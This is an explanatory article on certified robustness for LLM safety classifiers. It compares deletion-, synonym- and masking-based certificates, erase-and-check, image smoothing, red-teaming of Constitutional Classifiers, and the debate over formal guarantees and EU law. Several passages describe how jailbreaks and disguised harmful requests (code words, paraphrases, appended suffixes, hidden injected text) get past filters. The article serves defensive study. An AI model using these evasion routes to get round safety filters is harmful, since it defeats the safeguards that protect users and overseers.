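AdaptDel deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so that roughly the same number remains. An attacker who inserts words therefore changes the deletion rate, and the proof by Huang and colleagues accounts for this. They tested the method on spam detection and on Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts one of five ratings. Misclassified texts count as zero in the average radii.

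| Minimum deletion rate | Substitutions that a 99% vote survives at this rate | Spam: accuracy | Spam: average radius | Yelp: accuracy | Yelp: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 98.2% | 0.5 | 67.9% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 1 | 98.0% | 1.6 | 65.3% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 6 | 97.7% | 6.3 | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 13 | 97.7% | 11.6 | 48.4% | 1.4 |

Deleting 95% of the words barely affects spam detection, presumably because clues to spam occur throughout a message. Predicting a star rating depends on finer detail. Detecting harmful prompts may be more like predicting ratings, and many harmful prompts are short. At a 90% deletion rate, a 20-word prompt keeps about two words. If the harm depends on two particular words occurring together, both remain in only 1% of the copies, so the combination has little effect on the majority vote.

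A version with deletion rates tuned to text length raised the average radius for spam to 12.4 edits. At least half of the spam test messages had certified regions containing 10^72 or more texts. But an average message has 228 words, so rewriting one 15-word sentence can take it outside a typical region. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

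Each certificate takes 5,000 model runs, or about two to four seconds on one A100 processor, which is fast enough for many uses. Its error probability is at most 5%. The spam test set had 2,378 messages, and the Yelp test set had 10,000 reviews. At a minimum rate of 90%, AdaptDel's average radius was 2.9 edits on 25,000 film reviews and 5.7 edits on 6,454 news articles.

### Replacing or hiding words

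Deletion leaves broken text, which a language model may classify badly. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces some words with synonyms instead. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The program then makes 1,000 variants with synonyms, keeps the largest group of variants with similar meanings, and takes a majority vote of the labels that ChatGPT-3.5 gives them. On 2,000 examples per dataset, the average radius, measured in word substitutions, was 1.6 for film-review sentiment, 3.5 for news topics and 1.2 for school mathematics problems. Generating and classifying the variants was about 6.8 times as fast as in an earlier method that has a language model fill in the missing words.

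These radii are not proven in the sense of the earlier sections. The proof requires that a variant not depend on the words that were replaced, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. If an attacker changes "poison" to "water", the program draws synonyms of "water". The formula also contains a stability factor that Wang and colleagues estimate by assuming that two events are independent. They also count votes only among the variants they keep, and Khilji and colleagues showed for Gaussian noise that this can produce false certificates. The radius applies only to the shortened input, and changing one word of the full text could change which words the language model keeps.

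Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens from the model and train it to recognize harmful requests from the remaining tokens. The attacker may change tokens in the user's text but not in the system's template. At their recommended setting, the model receives 70% of the user's tokens. On 100 harmful behaviours from the benchmark JailbreakBench, the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for effective tokens, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens, based on 100,000 randomly masked copies of each input, and about 450 hours of H100 processor time to compute all the certificates.

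The attack results are useful evidence, but the radius does not follow from the proof. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request in every copy, but would comply with any copy that contained one particular token. If an attacker puts that token into the prompt, it appears in 70% of the copies, so the majority complies. At this setting, vote shares alone can't certify even one changed token. The published theorem allows this certification because its inequality is weaker than the one the proof derives. Even the published inequality could give a radius of at most 7 with 100,000 copies.

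A valid certificate of this kind requires hiding more than half of the tokens. If the model sees only 10% of a 100-token prompt, changing up to six tokens cannot overturn a unanimous vote. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy at this level of masking fell to 34% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) proposes a simpler method called erase-and-check, which runs a filter on the whole prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to d. If the filter flags a harmful prompt, the method will therefore still block that prompt after an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end. This is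 the guarantee that matters most for a safety filter, but the method doesn't similarly guarantee that harmless prompts will get through.

If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, one of the shortened versions is P itself. If the filter flags P, the program therefore blocks the attack. This guarantee covers the whole input space, because it holds for every prompt P that the filter flags and every suffix of up to d tokens, and it requires neither noise nor a refusal output. It does not ensure that the label "acceptable" is stable, so it is consistent with the path argument about neighbouring prompts.

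The number of times the filter must run depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A suffix of up to 20 tokens requires 21 runs. If up to three added tokens can be anywhere in a 100-token prompt, the filter has to check 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 versions of the prompt.

More checks also cause more false alarms. "Explain how to make a bomb calorimeter" is a harmless request about a laboratory instrument, but erasing the last word leaves a request that a filter should flag. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of the versions at each length, 21 checks could block up to 21% of harmless prompts. The guarantee also depends on the filter recognizing the plain request. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, 12.4% of GCG attacks succeeded against erase-and-check. This is compatible with the guarantee if the filter missed the plain request or the attacker changed more than the method allows.

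### Changes to an image

An attacker can alter the image in a prompt without changing the text. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use Gaussian noise to certify against such attacks. They keep the text fixed, give the model many noisy copies of the image, and have a second language model judge each answer harmful or harmless. They then compute the usual ℓ2 radius for the majority judgement. They note that text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise, and leave text changes for future work.

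Researchers tested the open model LLaVA 1.6 on a published set of harmful requests, each with an image that an attacker could alter. With noise of σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. One of the requests they examined individually got no certificate because the model mostly answered it harmfully. Certification took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors with 100 noisy copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. Using 100 copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 copies give.

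The judge can also make mistakes. Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid for any error rate below 50%, but the proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. Suppose it labels 20% of harmful answers as harmless and never mislabels harmless ones. If only 45% of the answers are harmless, the judge labels 45% + 20% · 55% = 56% as harmless, and the system may certify "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful.

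### Changes to text and image together

Some inputs, such as memes, can be harmful even when their text and image are each innocuous. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* covers an attacker who appends up to d tokens to the text and changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. Certifying the text and image separately is not enough, because changing both within their separate limits can still alter the joint label.

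The experiments test LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for text with images, on 400 examples from the Hateful Memes dataset whose text and image are unsafe only in combination. The averages below cover the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a useful certificate.

| Method | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
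| Both | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

For a 224-by-224 colour image, a radius of 3.76 allows changing every colour value by about 2.5 brightness steps. The method certified 38% of the examples with three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, and almost none with five or more tokens. If the attacker can change tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average falls to 0.33 tokens, because changing one or two is often enough to alter the classifier's decision.

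These radii depend heavily on an unusually low threshold. The system flags an input if the probability that the classifier calls a noisy copy unsafe is above 0.0046%, whereas an ordinary majority vote requires 50%. For image changes alone, lowering the threshold this far adds 3.91σ to the radius. With σ = 1, if the classifier calls exactly half of an input's noisy copies unsafe, the input gets a radius of 3.91 instead of the zero it would get under majority voting.

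The low threshold makes an "unsafe" label easy to keep and a "safe" label very hard to establish. Even if none of 10,000 noisy copies is unsafe, the 99% upper limit on the unsafe probability is 0.046%, ten times the threshold. With this many copies, an operator therefore cannot confirm at that confidence that any input's unsafe probability is below the threshold.

An attack on 20 examples, kept within the certified limits, got the classifier to label about 74% of the noisy copies safe on average. This did not break the certificates, but a majority vote over those copies would have let a typical attack of that strength through.

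Computing a certificate with 10,000 copies takes about 500 seconds on an H100 processor. A faster variant takes 44 seconds but reduces the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the text limit from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens. At either speed, the method is more practical for auditing selected inputs than for screening live traffic.

### How real prompts vary

The table compares some ways of disguising a harmful request with the certificates that would cover them. It leaves out changes to images and assumes that the classifier correctly classifies the undisguised request as harmful.

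| Change to the request | Size | Text certificates that include the change |
|---|---|---|
| Two misspelled words | 2 edits | Word-edit certificates of radius 2 or more |
| A harmful term replaced three times by a harmless one | 3 edits | Word-edit certificates of radius 3 or more |
| A meaningless string at the end | 20 tokens | Erase-and-check, with 21 filter runs |
| A story placed before the request | 200 tokens | Erase-and-check from the front, with 201 filter runs |
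| A complete paraphrase or translation | nearly every word | None at the radii reported |
| A request scattered through a computer program | hundreds of tokens | None at the radii reported |

Word-edit certificates work well for misspellings, which leave the meaning intact and need few edits. Code words are harder, because the same text can be harmful or innocent. If a certificate guarantees that a text stays labeled "harmful" when someone replaces the name of a chemical with "food flavoring" three times, the classifier must also flag a cook who sends the same text and means it literally. To distinguish the two, a classifier would need information beyond the text, such as the rest of the conversation.

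Activations are a more promising basis for certifying a classifier against paraphrases, since texts with similar meanings tend to have similar activations. A proof would have to show that the network maps every paraphrase of a harmful request into a region that the classifier flags. Kezins and colleagues verify only that the classifier flags a given region, and they consider analyzing the whole network an open problem.

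## What uncertified inputs do to a safety claim

Some inputs to a safety classifier will always lack certificates. The safety claim that the remaining certificates can support depends mostly on who chooses the inputs. Certified accuracy limits the error rate if inputs resemble the test data, but not if an attacker can send any input.

### Three assumptions about the inputs

Suppose inputs come from the same distribution as the test set, and an attacker can change each one by up to ε without changing its true label. Certified accuracy then bounds the error rate as follows.

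1. Let x be the original input, y its true label and x′ the changed input.
2. If the classifier labels x correctly and has a valid certificate of radius ε there, it also gives x′ the label y, which is still correct.
3. Every error on a changed input therefore comes from an original that the classifier mislabelled or could not certify.
4. The share of such originals is one minus the certified accuracy, so the error rate under attack cannot be higher than that.

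A test measures certified accuracy only on a sample. If 7,000 of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs are correctly labelled and certified, the standard error is √(0.7 · 0.3 / 10,000), or 0.46 percentage points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from 70% gives a lower limit of about 69.2% at 95% confidence. The error rate under attack is then at most about 30.8%, or 30.9% if the certificates come from randomized smoothing and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The true error rate may be much lower, because the bound counts every uncertified input as an error.

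A single figure for all inputs can also hide the errors that matter most. If 9,900 of the 10,000 test inputs are harmless and 100 are harmful, all 7,000 certified inputs could be harmless. The operator therefore needs a separate figure for harmful inputs. If 70 of the 100 are correctly labelled and certified, the lower limit is only about 62% because the sample is small.

The 30.8% bound no longer holds if the distribution shifts. Suppose 10% of traffic is now in a language that the test set did not include, and the rest is unchanged. The classifier could be wrong about everything in the new language, so the bound rises to 10% + 0.9 · 30.8%, or 37.7%. An operator who doesn't know how much the traffic has changed can't make this correction, and the test then supports no bound.

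Average coverage, however high, gives no limit either if an attacker can pick any input. The attacker needs only one harmful input that the classifier labels acceptable, and can then send it again. If the classifier misses one in 10,000 ordinary harmful requests, even someone who picks 30,000 of them at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

Certification on demand still helps in this case. An attacker who gets a certified "acceptable" label at radius ε must have changed a flagged request by more than ε or started from a harmful request that the classifier fails to flag.

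### Accepting, blocking or reviewing the gap

An operator who certifies inputs on demand has to decide what happens to those without a certificate. Suppose a million harmless requests and a thousand harmful ones arrive each day, and the classifier divides them as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Classifier's result | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable", certified | 900,000 | 20 |
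| "Acceptable", uncertified | 95,000 | 80 |
| "Harmful", uncertified | 4,000 | 200 |
| "Harmful", certified | 1,000 | 700 |

Under the review policy in the next table, human reviewers check the uncertified requests labelled acceptable, and the system blocks those labelled harmful. The reviewers catch 90% of the harmful requests they see and wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones.

| Policy for uncertified requests | Harmful requests that pass | Harmless requests blocked | Requests to review |
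|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 300 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Follow the label anyway | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Block them all | 20 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Review or block, depending on the label | 28 | 5,950 | 95,080 |

Blocking every uncertified request stops 80 more harmful requests than following the label does, but it also blocks 95,000 more harmless ones, or almost 1,200 for each additional harmful request stopped. Reviewing uncertified requests instead avoids most of these false refusals, but at one minute each it takes nearly 1,600 hours of work a day, or about 200 full-time jobs.

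A second classifier could replace the reviewers. In the production system that Perez and Sharma describe, a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. But the probe selects exchanges that look suspicious, not ones that lack a certificate.

That system refuses 0.05% of traffic. To refuse no more than that while blocking all uncertified inputs, a classifier would have to certify at least 99.95% of its traffic. The best certified accuracy among the recent image results above was 84.3%, at a very small radius.

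Blocking uncertified requests still does not prove that the accepted requests are harmless. A certificate shows only that a label is stable, so a harmful request can have a certified "acceptable" label. The 20 harmful requests with this label pass under every policy, and an attacker who finds one can send it a thousand times.

Blocking also gives attackers a way to disrupt the service. Suppose an attacker hides text in a document that a user later asks the model to summarize. If the hidden text changes a certified harmless input by at most ε, the label stays "acceptable", but the changed input may not be certified, in which case the system would block it. To rule this out, the original input would have to be robust at radius 2ε.

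### Certificates for the "harmful" label only

The main danger for a safety classifier is that an attacker turns a "harmful" label into "acceptable". A one-sided certificate covers only this danger, by guaranteeing that a flagged input stays flagged under every change of up to ε. It does not apply to inputs labelled acceptable.

One can build a filter with such certificates from any base filter by also blocking every input within ε of one it flags. If the base filter flags numbers from 0.5 upwards and ε is 0.1, the new filter blocks everything from 0.4 upwards. Every input that the base filter flags then has a one-sided certificate of radius 0.1, but the added inputs don't. For example, the new filter blocks 0.42 but passes 0.35, which is only 0.07 away.

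This guarantee covers the whole input space. It doesn't contradict the connectedness lemma, because the lemma applies only if acceptable inputs also have a ball with a constant label around them. The guarantee does lead to false refusals, here of the harmless inputs between 0.4 and 0.5.

Blocking every uncertified input gives the same one-sided guarantee. If the certification method is exact, it also blocks the same inputs, because in both designs an input passes only if the base filter flags nothing within ε of it. An incomplete method blocks more inputs. In either case, the system never needs to certify a "harmful" label at runtime, since it blocks those inputs anyway.

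If the score has a known Lipschitz constant L, lowering the threshold is enough. Changing an input by at most ε lowers its score by at most Lε, so if the base filter flags scores of at least τ, the new filter should flag scores of at least τ − Lε. With τ = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the new threshold is 0.4. If the developer can prove only that L is at most 2, the threshold has to be 0.3, which causes more false refusals.

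For text, erase-and-check gives a one-sided guarantee against added tokens. So does a simple keyword filter that blocks every prompt containing a certain word, since adding any number of other words before or after that word never gets a blocked prompt through. The filter fails if someone replaces the word.

Substitutions are harder to cover because a harmful prompt and a harmless one can differ by a single word. A filter with a one-sided certificate of radius 1 for "How do I kill people?" must also block "How do I kill weeds?"

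### Evidence from red-teaming

The published evidence for the classifiers Anthropic uses comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with the developer's permission, rather than from certificates. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Perez and Sharma offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that gets detailed answers to each of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitting 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

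This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test using kinds of attack absent from its training, the later version blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the 4,720 hours of human testing are evidence only about the prototype, and the later version also had a different set of rules.

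*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four newer systems. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
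| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier (production) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities and added only 3.5% as much computation as the oldest system did. The difference in robustness is less certain than the rates suggest. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but testers learn from their failures. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards and questions changed during the programme.

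No one in the bounty programme found an attack that got the third system in the table to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But Perez and Sharma report that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and substantial effort.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the production system in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, this would put the success rate below about 1.5 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. At that upper bound, an attacker who made 100,000 similar attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

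Red-teaming can test things that certificates leave out. Testers can rewrite a request completely, spread it over a long conversation and check whether the answer would actually help someone cause harm. They also test the whole system. During the bounty programme for the prototype, a deployment error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the output. A proof about the classifier would have missed this, because the classifier's labels were right. The time testers need also gives some idea of how hard an attack is to find. The one high-risk vulnerability they found in the production system took 30 hours.

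Certificates cover attacks that nobody has tried. If the filter in erase-and-check flags a request, the method is guaranteed to flag that request with any suffix of twenty tokens added. There are about 10^94 such suffixes, and testing could try only a negligible share of them. The proof also does not depend on how skilled or motivated the testers were. Certificates and red-teaming therefore complement each other, since certificates cover small changes of a defined kind and red-teaming provides evidence about the rest.

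### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers think powerful AI systems need guarantees much broader than local robustness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building such guarantees from three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in the model. The proof may show that violations never happen or set an upper limit on their probability.

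Their main argument is that testing cannot give enough confidence. Testers can overlook serious failures. ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Conclusions from tests also hold only if deployment inputs resemble the test inputs, which they don't when people actively look for weaknesses. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

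Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a limit on the probability of failure and a proof of it short enough for people to check. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. An exact robustness certificate would rank at level 9 or higher for the narrow property it proves, but that property is only that the label stays the same. The certificate does not cover effects on the world.

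A broader specification is hard to write for a chatbot. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it and what they do next, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a system optimizes for it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that such guarantees are achievable in the near term. Proofs apply to symbols and rules, but the threats that matter most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, for example, a developer would have to know where the user will post it and who will read it.

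One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, about 80% of the risk of failure in Mars missions comes from causes other than software. Dickson also points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot check that a published proof describes the system answering them. Robustness certificates have the same problem because each applies only to one exact set of weights.

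*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a model of the world need not be exact. It can be deliberately cautious, for example by establishing that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its value. A guarantee can also limit the probability of failure, such as "at most a 1% chance", instead of promising zero failures. If observations depart from the model, a monitor can switch the system to a safer backup.

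In the comments on that post, a critic calls it "risible" to claim that such cautious models can be both sound and informative. The critic supports monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This second argument goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions about the world is more useful if a monitor can detect when those assumptions fail.

Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson also criticizes, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Omohundro expected AI to produce proofs quickly and with few resources, and cited experts who predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI systems have since passed that level. This makes proofs easier to obtain, but Dickson had already granted that AI would help with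 proving and said the main difficulty was modelling and specification.

Another commenter said that proving a program behaves as specified is a natural extension of current methods. Proving that it will never damage anything else, however, requires a list of every way the rest of the world could come to harm. Omohundro then described the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure with properties that can be stated exactly, such as that a device never leaks its cryptographic keys.

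Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly favours verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical, partly because even simplified forms of checking a system's own meaning are NP-complete. As with network verification, this is a worst-case result, so some systems may be easier to check.

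The two sides disagree less about safety classifiers than it seems. Both accept that proofs work for exactly stated properties and that nobody has an exact definition of a harmful request. Robustness certificates avoid the need for a definition by using the classifier's own label as the reference. Researchers can therefore prove robustness today, but the certificates cannot establish that the label is right.

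### What standards and law ask for

The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how to use formal methods to assess robustness. It states that local robustness guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset", whereas global properties hold for all possible inputs. It also notes that global properties are harder to specify where individual inputs, such as pixels, have no meaning of their own.

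Under the ISO/IEC standard, a stability criterion must hold throughout a stated domain, not just for a set of examples. Developers must define the inputs and outputs it covers and the property they expect. For text, ISO/IEC suggest limiting the domain by an attribute such as maximum sentence length. A certified accuracy of 70% on a test set would not meet such a criterion for all prompts up to that length, but a proof of global robustness with refusals could meet a suitably worded one.

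The EU's AI Act requires less precision. Article 15, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Providers must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not mention formal proofs or a minimum radius.

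Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to accidental faults and treats deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". Robustness certificates against attackers therefore belong mainly under cybersecurity, despite their name. The Act accepts some remaining risk, since no provider can foresee every attack. It also applies to whole systems, so a proof about one network would be only part of the evidence. Nolte and colleagues expect technical standards and guidelines to settle how to measure robustness. A provider that follows a standard approved for this purpose is presumed to comply.

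Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or to decide university admissions. Guarding a general chatbot does not by itself make a classifier high-risk. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to these dates.

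### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists claims that an operator might make about a safety classifier and the evidence that would justify each.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "No change of up to ε alters the label of this input." | A valid certificate at that input for the deployed weights and code, with its error probability if it comes from sampling |
| "For inputs like our test data, at least 69.2% keep the correct label under any change of up to ε that preserves the true label." | 7,000 of 10,000 randomly drawn inputs correctly labelled and certified, and a stated confidence of 95% |
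| "No two inputs within ε of each other get opposite labels." | A proof of global robustness with a refusal output, and the refusal rate on real traffic |
| "If our base filter flags a request, no change of up to ε gets it through." | A one-sided proof for the permitted changes, the share of harmful test requests that the base filter flags, and the rate of false refusals |
| "Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts." | Records of the tests, with the testers' skills, time, rewards and target questions, and the definition of success |
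| "The system has an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15." | An assessment of the whole system against its intended purpose, the state of the art and the remaining risks |
| "No harmful request can get past the classifier." | An exact definition of harm and a proof that the classifier flags every input that meets it, which nobody has produced for a general-purpose language model |
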